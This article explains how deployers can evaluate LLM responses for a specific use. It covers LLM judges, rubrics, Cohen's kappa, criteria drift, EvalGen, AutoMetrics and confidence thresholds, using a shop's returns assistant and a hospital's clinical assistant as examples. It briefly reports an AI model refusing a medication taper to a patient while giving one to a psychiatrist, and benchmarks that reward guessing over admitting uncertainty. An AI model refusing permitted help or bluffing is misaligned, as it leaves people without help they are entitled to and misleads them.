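# Combining human feedback and automated metrics to evaluate LLM responses for a specific use

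## What does it mean to evaluate an LLM's responses for a particular use?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to reply to whatever a user types. Evaluating its responses means grading them against some standard, such as whether the facts are right, whether the reply does what the user needed, or whether it could hurt anyone. Researchers and developers publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of scoring the answers. A high score is a sign that a model is broadly capable.

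An organisation that uses an LLM must decide what a good response is for its own users, grade thousands of responses against that definition, and then use the results to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or improve it. People can do the grading, but this is slow and costs money. Automated metrics (scores that a computer produces without a person) are fast and cheap, but they make errors of their own and tend to repeat them. Much of the practical difficulty is in combining the two.

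### Why a general score is not enough

A shop might use an LLM assistant to answer customers' questions about returns, such as how long they have, whether they can return an opened item, and when they will get their refund. A hospital might use one to advise clinicians, who describe a patient and ask what to do next.

A customer who asks for the return deadline wants a date and perhaps one exception, so three paragraphs of policy make the answer worse. But an equally brief answer to a clinician can leave out something important. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 real consultations in which a generalist doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Depending on the model, following the LLM's advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were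 omissions, such as a test or a drug that the answer left out. Length itself is still the wrong thing to grade, because prompts that pushed for completeness improved the general-purpose models but worsened the specialised clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering.

It is harder to judge whether caution makes a response better or worse. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave models matched versions of clinical problems, written as if from different people. In one pair, a patient on a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, has ten days of pills left and no prescriber for six weeks, and asks how to taper off. Claude Opus gave the patient no schedule in any of its five graded responses, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist treating such a patient asked. The wording also differed between the two versions, so the credential may not explain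 the whole difference. Gringras counts the refusal to the patient as a harm in itself, and a hospital tool that refused to give its own psychiatrists a schedule would be failing at its job.

In the shop, an LLM can sometimes be right to hesitate. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's real return policy, which accepts items in "unused" condition without defining what that means for a given product. Handing the case to a human agent is one of the seven allowed outcomes. Hesitating over a simple question about the deadline, however, only wastes the customer's time.

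Citing a correct source does not necessarily make up for a wrong answer. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that passengers could claim a reduced fare after they had travelled. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which gave the correct rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

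For the clinicians' assistant, sources can be close to a requirement. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that exclusion. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A correct recommendation that gives no basis may therefore be a poor response in the hospital, even though it would be acceptable in the shop.

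A general benchmark averages over all of this, usually without telling the graders who is asking. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, measured how much that matters. They took questions from five common benchmark datasets and added invented details about the user and the purpose. Without the details, human raters preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the raters had them, the order reversed, to 53% for GPT-4o against 33%. Telling only the raters was not enough to change the human ranking, so much of the reversal probably reflects how well each model used the extra information. (Automated graders did switch sides on the context alone.)

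The human ratings cover only 100 questions for each pair of models, and the models are now old. But raters who had context also cited style less often to justify their verdicts, as one would expect if raters without it had been guessing what the user needed. Malaviya and colleagues also had another model rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of reader. In its ratings, the answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, so a general leaderboard may be a poor guide to choosing an assistant for clinicians.

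### Who or what does the grading

A human label is a person's judgment of a response, and in most of what follows it is the reference for everything else. Expert raters supply the labels that need knowledge of the subject. Expert labels are expensive, and Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 of them to cover the possible actions in their 100 cases. Crowd raters, whom researchers hire through online platforms, cost less. They can tell whether a reply about returns is clear and polite, but few could tell whether a dose is right.

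Users also provide signals about a response when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, edit a draft before using it, or abandon the conversation. These signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. A customer who closes the chat may have found the answer or given up, and a clinician who rewrites a sentence may be correcting an error or may just dislike the phrasing.

Even deliberate ratings from qualified people can miss important aspects of a response's quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate answers to dilemmas from their own practice, and separately checked the literature that the answers cited. The physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the citations. The study was small, with five physicians at each stage, and it did not assess whether the advice was clinically correct. The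 result is still a good reason to measure physicians' satisfaction and the correctness of answers separately.

The simplest automated metric is a code check, a short program that tests something with one right answer. In one returns task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the answer depends on whether the return window is 45 days or 30, and a program can look for the right number. When the assistant also processes the return, code can check the shop's records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) passes an attempt at such a task only if the assistant takes the right actions, with the right details and in the right order, gives the right reply, leaves the records in the right state and does nothing forbidden.

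Many questions can be answered correctly in different words. An evaluator can allow for this by measuring how similar a response is to a reference answer written in advance, either by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses both methods as well as LLM judges.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's responses. It usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that each name one quality a response must have. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes concrete instructions for writing clinical rubrics. Every item must have a yes-or-no answer. For example, an item should require the response to give the patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, because an item that only required "mentioning" the value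 would let a wrong number through. For safety-critical decisions, one item checks that the response does not make a particular dangerous recommendation. Even rubrics this specific are provisional, because people change their criteria once they start grading actual outputs.

LLM judges can also misjudge answers to questions they are able to answer themselves. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrong answers to ten maths questions. It accepted them in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt also showed an answer GPT-4 had worked out separately, it accepted them in 3 of 20.

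An LLM judge without tools can check a response only against its prompt and what it learned in training. It can't confirm that a refund reached the customer's account, or that a dose matches the current prescribing information if neither source covers it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer judges that use tools to check such facts.

A learned reward model is similar to an LLM judge. Developers typically train it on human choices between responses until it can predict which one people would prefer. It returns a single number, the reward, and may not explain it. Developers mainly use reward models in training, to teach the model under development to produce responses that score higher.

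People and LLM judges can score one response alone or compare two. Comparing is often easier, and it picks up small differences that separate scores miss. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 190 for 20. The larger drawback for a deployer is that the winner may still be bad. For example, the more polite of two replies may win even though both give the wrong return deadline. Comparison works for choosing between two versions of a prompt, but deciding whether to release an assistant requires judging each response on its own.

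LLM judges are recent. For most of the 2000s and 2010s, researchers who could not afford human ratings relied on BLEU (2002) for translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference. These metrics are quick and reproducible, but they work poorly for open questions because answers with opposite meanings, such as "you can return it" and "you can't return it", can share almost all their words.

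The MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues did much to change the practice. They wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, at least on general questions and when accuracy, relevance and creativity were combined into one preference. The study largely left safety aside. It is evidence that LLM judges can work, but it doesn't show whether a given judge works on questions about returns or sedatives.

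### What "85% agreement" means

To find out, a deployer builds a calibration set by having people and the judge grade the same responses. Suppose the shop does this with 200 of its assistant's replies, and people call 160 good and 40 bad.

| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 152 | 16 | 168 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge passes 152 of the 160 good replies, so its sensitivity is 0.95. It fails 24 of the 40 bad ones, so its specificity is 0.60. Some authors swap the two names because they treat the bad response as the thing to detect. The judge and the people agree on 152 + 24 = 176 of the 200 replies, or 88%.

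That 88% sounds better than it is, because most of the replies are good and a judge that nearly always says "pass" will nearly always be right. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It asks how often the two would agree if each kept its own overall pass rate but handed out verdicts at random. The judge passes 168 of 200 (0.84) and people pass 160 of 200 (0.80), so by chance both would pass a reply 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.672 of the time, and both would fail it 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032 of the time. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.704. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the judge actually fills:

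kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.59 counts as "moderate" on the commonly used Landis and Koch scale, reprinted in *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus of US case law.

A judge that passed every reply would agree with people on all 160 good ones, so its agreement would be 80%, only eight points below the real judge's. The agreement expected by chance would also be 80%, so its kappa would be 0. Its sensitivity would be 1, but its specificity would be 0 because it would never stop a bad reply.

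The table shows details that kappa does not. Of the 168 replies that the first judge passes, 16 are bad, so if the shop sends every reply that passes, about one customer in ten gets a bad answer. The judge also passes 84% of the assistant's replies, while people pass 80%, an error that a few human labels can correct.

Kappa depends on how common bad responses are. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the assistant improves until only 5% of its replies are bad, agreement rises to 93% and kappa falls to 0.44. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 between one judge and human annotators on one kind of violation. On two others that hardly ever occurred, kappa was just below zero despite high raw agreement. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore safer measures for a deployer whose worst errors are rare.

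An agreement rate also depends on which responses it includes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) re-ran MT-Bench with 21 judges and found agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, which they take as proof that raw agreement badly overstates a judge's ability. They are right that it overstates it, but the gap is probably inflated because their agreement rates leave out ties and their kappas seem to count them. The original MT-Bench study found 66% agreement with ties included, against 33% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.49, within their range. On those figures, about half of the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.49 comes from including ties and the rest from correcting for chance.

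Finally, a judge's kappa needs to be compared with the kappa between humans doing the same task. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 LLM judges, human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. The two physicians who scored responses for Gringras reached 0.58, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For the ambiguous returns in DRIP-R, Borkakoty and colleagues had pairs of expert annotators rate conversations on five-point scales. The annotators chose the same number 23% of the time and came within one point 72% of the time, and most of their kappas were at or below chance. A judge with a kappa of 0.59 would be mediocre compared with the annotators in *Judge's Verdict*, but about as good as a second physician in Gringras's study. In DRIP-R, the experts had to discuss the conversations until they agreed before there was anything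 to compare a judge with.

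## How are the criteria for a use case worked out?

Agreement between a judge and a person is only useful if both are grading the right things, and teams often work out what those are informally. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on LLMs. Their evaluation practices ranged from "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and sees whether the answers seem right, to company-wide procedures. Some teams collected plenty of results but couldn't act on them because they couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from the prompt, the documents the system had looked up or the model. A count of replies that state the wrong return deadline gives a much better clue to the cause than a low score for "helpfulness", and a team can arrive at specific criteria like this by starting from the failures it sees.

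### Reading outputs and noting what is wrong

In error analysis, someone who knows the subject reads whole conversations from real use, including any records the assistant looked up, and writes free-form notes on what is wrong. If one mistake leads to others, the reader notes the first. The reader then sorts the notes into groups, counts each group, and carries on until new conversations stop changing the list of groups. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to test AI products, borrowed the method from qualitative social research and explain it in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025).

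In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar suggest starting with about 100 varied conversations. A person should read at least the first 30 without an LLM's suggestions, which could bias what the person notices. After that, an LLM can propose groups and look for similar cases, but someone still has to check its work. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of an LLM that files complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, so the team never learns how many users find the product slow.

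Suppose the shop's returns manager reads 100 conversations and writes notes such as "Told her 30 days, but she bought it in December, so it's 45" or "Asked if opened headphones can go back. Three paragraphs, no yes or no." The manager also notices that the assistant never links to the return label, because it isn't connected to the label system. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* recommends recording problems like this even though the model doesn't cause them. Engineers can fix the missing link without further evaluation.

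Reading conversations until no new kinds of failure turn up works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. A random sample of 100 conversations will almost certainly include a failure that affects one conversation in 20, since the chance of missing it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But for a failure that affects one in 100, the chance of missing it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The hospital therefore needs to write a criterion against dangerous drug recommendations even if none appears in its sample.

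### Turning the notes into criteria

Suppose the manager finds a fault other than the missing link in 44 of the 100 conversations and sorts those 44 by the first such fault in each. This could produce these five criteria.

| What went wrong | Conversations | Criterion | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 14 | States the return deadline that the policy sets for this item and purchase date | Code |
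| Answer buried or missing | 11 | Answers the customer's question in the first two sentences | LLM judge |
| Asks again for the order number | 8 | Does not ask for an order number that the customer has already given | Code |
| Announces a refund that has not gone out | 6 | Says a refund has gone out only if the shop's records show it | LLM judge and code |
| Decides a case that the policy leaves open | 5 | Passes the case to a person when the policy does not settle it | LLM judge |

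Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer. Husain and Shankar prefer this to a five-point scale because raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and tend to choose the middle when they are unsure.

Code can check criteria that follow a fixed rule, such as the deadline, which a program can calculate from the order record. The refund criterion needs both a judge and code, because a judge has to recognise the many ways of saying that money is on its way, and code has to check the records to confirm that it is. The last criterion requires interpreting the policy itself, so it will probably need the most human labels.

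The shop should not build all of these checks at once. hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) advises fixing the prompt first, since many failures occur because nobody told the model what was preferred. If the shop's prompt never asked for a direct answer, adding a sentence to it may fix most of the 11 buried answers. An LLM judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and regular maintenance, so it is worth building only for failures that persist. Severity weights are also needed because the counts measure how often a failure happens, not how serious it is, and six false announcements of a refund may matter more than 11 buried answers.

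Even a clearly worded criterion may have little effect on the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health benchmark with written grading criteria, with responses from two models, Gemma and LLaMA. The researchers reversed only the meaning of the criteria. A judge that followed them would have changed its verdict every time, but the judge being tested did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may be faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. The shop can run a similar test by altering a good reply to break one criterion and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

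### Building a rubric from existing comments

Some deployers already have thousands of comments from users, too many to sort by hand. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians' comments and star ratings from about 22,000 patient visits for which a commercial AI system had written the notes. An LLM read the comments in batches and proposed yes-or-no questions about the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and plan. The researchers merged near-duplicates and dropped questions that did not apply to every visit.

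They then tested whether a judge could enforce each question. They took ten notes that passed, had an LLM rewrite each one to fail, and discarded the question if the judge caught fewer than 70% of the rewrites. From what remained, they looked for the set of questions with the highest value of

score = α × coverage + (1 − α) × diversity − λ × (number of questions)

Coverage is the share of comments that at least one question addresses, and diversity is high when the questions address different comments. The weights α and λ set how much diversity and brevity count.

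The final checklist had 25 questions and covered 98.8% of the comments. A ten-question checklist that an LLM wrote without seeing any comments covered 97.8%, so an LLM can guess the topics that clinicians care about. The comments seem to have helped with the detail. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred note scored significantly higher on the 25-question checklist but not on the ten-question one. Some of that advantage may come from the number of questions, because 25 can separate two notes more finely than ten.

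*AutoLibra* applies a similar idea to agents, which are LLM systems that carry out tasks. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) had an LLM split each comment people made about an agent into separate points, tie each point to something the agent did, and group similar behaviours into criteria with a definition and examples. They checked how many of the points matched a judge's verdicts on those criteria. The best sets of criteria matched 60% to 88% of the points, depending on the task, and removing the examples of good and bad behaviour lowered the figure by up to 30%. The shop would benefit from including a passing and a failing reply with every criterion it gives an LLM judge.

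### How EvalGen matches checks to a person's grades

A written criterion can be checked in many different ways, and its author may not know which one is right until they run the check. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a research tool for choosing among these checks in five steps.

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt of the system under test and suggests pass-or-fail criteria. The user edits, deletes and adds to them, and chooses code or an LLM judge for each.
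2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python functions or as prompts for a judge. EvalGen runs every candidate on all the outputs and throws out functions that crash.
3. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the candidates suggest are bad and outputs that look good, so that the grades include some of each.
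4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best fits the grades, subject to a limit on how many good outputs it may reject.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks fit, and the user can return to the criteria and start again.

Two numbers measure the fit of a set of checks, and a third combines them:

coverage = bad outputs that at least one check fails / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that at least one check fails / all good outputs

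alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Coverage is the specificity of the whole set, and the false failure rate is one minus the set's sensitivity. The shop's judge from the calibration table has a specificity of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.95, so its coverage is 0.60, its false failure rate is 0.05 and its alignment is 0.74.

An output fails if it fails any one check, so each new check can catch more bad outputs but also reject more good ones. If their errors were independent, five checks that each wrongly fail 3% of good outputs would together reject about 14% of them. A short list of criteria that people care about is therefore better than a long one.

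Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, EvalGen needed four checks and SPADE needed nine. EvalGen had 73% coverage and SPADE had 49%, with the same false failure rate of 39%. On 84 summaries of medical calls, both tools had 33% coverage and a 10% false failure rate, but EvalGen used three checks instead of five. EvalGen also used only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had all of the labels.

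The comparison favours human input, though the humans were the researchers, who wrote the criteria and graded the outputs. Both tools performed poorly in absolute terms. EvalGen's medical checks missed 18 of the 27 bad summaries, and its product checks rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. Neither set of checks would have been accurate enough to screen text for clinicians or customers.

### Criteria drift

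The paper is better known for its trial of the tool with nine practitioners, who had all built LLM systems for a company or product. They had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a system that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria. But when asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the practitioners answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

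Much of the difficulty was that participants were still deciding what they wanted. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were.

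Participants could also agree on the wording of a criterion but mean different things by it. Several wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the system should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same function, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the second person's grades. More grading would not have helped the first person, because none of the candidate functions checked for what that person meant.

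The study strongly suggests that people can't write a complete rubric before they see outputs, but they can still write some criteria in advance. The returns policy already sets the deadline the assistant should give, and doctors know which drug combinations are dangerous before any model recommends one. *AI Evals* makes a similar exception for firm constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor. Criteria about tone, length or when to hand over to a person are harder to predict. A shop might require the assistant to pass disputed refunds to staff, and realise only after reading a few conversations how much the process annoys customers.

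It also matters why a criterion changed. Someone who relaxes "every name" to "most names" may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. The grades look the same in both cases. Mistaking one for the other does little harm in the shop, but in the hospital, a clinician who has read 200 answers with the same omission may stop seeing it as an omission. Evaluators should therefore loosen a safety criterion only for a reason that would have been as good before they saw the model's answers.

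Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle. They compare graders to judges in a court, who keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. Their study can't show whether this is right, because the sessions were short and nobody was grading a product they were responsible for. Only three participants reopened the tool to revise their criteria, although more than half were interested in doing so given more time. Husain and Shankar's advice to read before writing a rubric is not independent support, since Shankar contributed to both.

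Later studies confirm part of the finding. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) collected criteria from experts, ordinary users and five LLMs in nutrition and maths teaching, first from the prompt alone and again after showing them an output. Criteria drifted between the two stages, but experts often wrote their factual criteria from the prompt alone. After seeing the output, all three groups tended to write criteria about features it already contained. This is a reason to ask experts for criteria both before and after showing them an output. People, unlike the LLMs, also added criteria in response to errors and gaps in the output, so an LLM is a poor substitute for a person at this stage.

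*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a counterexample, a project in which experts in teaching wrote the criteria for a chatbot's LLM judge and made no major structural changes to them after using the chatbot. This is only one project, and chatting with a system may lead experts to rethink their criteria less than grading its answers one by one would.

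In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated a set of research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea repeated. Scores for the repeated idea had a reliability of only 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that everyone gave the same score both times. The weight that people gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. The repeated idea gained an average of 0.44 points out of ten, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Despite the paper's title, these results look more like inconsistency than a steady change in standards. Participants had to use a fixed list of eight qualities, so the study could not detect new criteria like those EvalGen's users kept wanting to add.

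### Keeping scores comparable when the rubric changes

A deployer can handle drift in the criteria by numbering each version of the rubric and storing that number with every label. When a criterion changes, people regrade the responses it affects. Otherwise, the calibration set mixes old and new standards, and people's changes of mind look like errors by the judge. Regrading would remove labels like the two thumbs-downs that one EvalGen user gave only to be consistent with earlier grades.

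Regrading takes much less work when each criterion has its own label. If the shop rewrites the rule about cases that the policy leaves open, it can recheck only the labels for that criterion. If it has only an overall thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each reply, it has to reread all 200.

Regrading also separates changes in the assistant from changes in the rubric. Suppose 82% of last month's replies passed under version 1 of the rubric, and 76% of this month's pass under version 2. If the shop regrades last month's replies under version 2 and only 71% pass, the assistant has improved by five points, and the fall from 82% to 76% is due to the stricter rubric.

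AutoLibra avoids some of this work by keeping existing definitions fixed and adding criteria as new failures appear. This preserves old scores, but it can't correct a criterion that was wrong from the start. *AI Evals* recommends a fresh error analysis after any significant change to the model or prompt, and typically every two to four weeks, with at least 100 new conversations each time.

### AutoMetrics: finding and weighting criteria from ratings

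Sometimes a team has ratings but no comments. A thumbs-down shows that a customer was unhappy, but not whether the problem was the deadline or the tone. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the reasons from the ratings.

Their method first has an LLM generate 17 candidate metrics from a description of the task and a sample of ratings: ten judges with one criterion each, five with detailed rubrics, and two whose prompts are tuned on the rated examples. It adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics, from which a search model and an LLM retrieve the 30 that seem most relevant. A regression then picks five of the 30 and gives each a weight. Finally, the method produces a report on the chosen metrics, with their weights and how well they match the ratings.

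The regression has to cope with few ratings and many metrics, some of which measure nearly the same thing. Ordinary regression can produce wild weights in this situation. Ryan and colleagues instead use partial least squares, which looks for the one weighted combination of metrics that varies most closely with the ratings:

w* = the w of length 1 that maximises cov(Xw, y)²

Here X is a table with a row for each response and a column for each metric, rescaled so that every metric has the same average and spread. The human ratings are y, and Xw is the combined score. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its correlation with the ratings. If three metrics for the returns assistant had correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The method ranks all 30 metrics by the size of their weights, keeps the top five, and fits the weights again. It then drops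 any LLM-written metric with a negative weight, since a judge that gives worse responses higher marks is probably doing so by coincidence.

Ryan and colleagues tested the result on five tasks. The plain LLM judge they compared it with got the same instructions as the human raters. The figures are Kendall correlations, where 1 means the metric ranks responses in the same order as people do and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

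| Task | Human rating | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 1–100 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 1–5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code completion | Accepted or rejected | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
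| Travel planning | 1–5 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics beat the plain judge in nine of the ten comparisons, though some margins were small. On the product descriptions from the EvalGen study, the correlation with Qwen rose from 0.27 to 0.38, an improvement of about 40%, although the paper gives it as 33.4%.

The exception was travel planning with GPT-4o-mini, where AutoMetrics had no useful relation to the ratings. With only 37 plans available for fitting, some of the 48 ready-made metrics will match the ratings by chance, and the regression can't separate them from the useful ones. In a separate test with Qwen, leaving out the ready-made metrics raised the correlation with the travel ratings from 0.33 to 0.43. The tool now leaves them out by default when it has fewer than 80 ratings.

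Ryan and colleagues varied the number of ratings on three datasets, and performance levelled off at about 80. A small team could collect that many in a day or two, but the plateau means that more ratings would not have fixed the weak results.

Even the better results are weak. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of t means that the metric orders a share (1 + t)/2 of all pairs as people did. That share is 57% at 0.15 and 69% at 0.38, compared with 50% for guessing. The 69% may understate the metric's accuracy on the product descriptions. When half the ratings are thumbs-up and half thumbs-down, about half of all pairs are tied, and the usual version of the statistic can't go much above 0.7. Correcting for that would raise the share to about 77%, but the metric would still misorder almost a quarter of the pairs in which people liked one description and disliked the other.

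Part of what remains is noise that no metric could predict. The scientists in Zhang and colleagues' study often failed to reproduce their own scores, and a programmer may reject a code suggestion for reasons unrelated to its quality. The rest is judgment that the five metrics don't capture. AutoMetrics was much better at detecting deliberate damage. On the three tasks that Ryan and colleagues report, it scored spoiled versions of a response lower in 81% to 98% of cases, though real responses usually differ in less obvious ways.

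For the returns assistant, then, AutoMetrics could suggest criteria that the manager had missed, but the manager should not use its combined score to decide whether to release a new version. Someone should also read the chosen metrics, because the regression can keep one that matches the ratings by chance. The hospital also has a problem with rare errors. A dangerous error that occurs once in 100 answers will probably appear at most once in 80 ratings, so a metric that detects it will get little or no weight, however much harm the error could do.

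## How do the stakes change what counts as accurate and reliable enough?

The stakes of a deployment are how much harm or cost an error causes and how easily someone can undo it. The shop can usually make up for a wrong return deadline by accepting the item late, but a hospital can't take back a fatal dose. The stakes affect how sure an assistant should be before it answers, how consistently it has to be right, and how much testing it takes to show that its worst errors are rare.

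### When an assistant should decline to answer

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (k = 1), answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. If one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones (k = 9), the threshold rises to 90%, and at k = 99 it is 99%.

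The penalty can also change which of two assistants is better. Imagine that both get the same 1,000 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 900 right. The second declines 200 and gets 784 of the other 800 right.

| Points lost for a wrong answer (k) | Confidence needed to answer | Score of the assistant that always answers | Score of the assistant that declines 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 900 | 784 |
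| 1 | 50% | 800 | 768 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 640 |
| 99 | 99% | −9,000 | −800 |

With no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the assistant that always answers scores higher. At k = 9, that assistant scores no better than a program that says "I don't know" to everything. At k = 99, both assistants score worse than that program, even though 98% of the second assistant's answers are right.

Most benchmarks set k at zero. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train models to guess. They propose stating the required confidence t in each question's instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for an error, which is the same rule as above with k written in terms of t. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% confidence as 2 points, but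 the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but think this is impractical for a general benchmark because harm depends on the application and its users. A deployer knows both. The shop might estimate that a right answer saves $2 of staff time and a wrong one costs $18 in refunds and complaints, which gives k = 9. The hospital will need several values of k, because a clumsy sentence in a referral letter and a dosing error have very different consequences.

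Declining can also do harm, as it did for the patient who was running out of alprazolam. If declining loses *a* points, answering is the better choice when *p* is greater than (*k* − *a*) / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 9, raising *a* from 0 to 4 lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. A high penalty for wrong answers is therefore not enough to justify a cautious assistant, because the deployer also has to consider what happens to the people the assistant turns away.

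Writing a confidence threshold into the prompt may have little effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by never answering.

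Training may eventually fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to adapt to a stated threshold, after an earlier attempt by other researchers failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. Until then, a deployer can apply the threshold with separate software. The software prompts the model for the probability that its answer is correct, adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers, and shows the answer only if the adjusted estimate meets the threshold. The questions used for the adjustment have to be similar to those in the deployer's own use. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than simply offering "I abstain".

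### Average accuracy and consistency

An assistant that processes a return might have to get eight steps right in a row, from finding the order to issuing the refund. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all eight about 66% of the time (0.95^8). To complete 95% of returns, it would have to get each step right 99.4% of the time.

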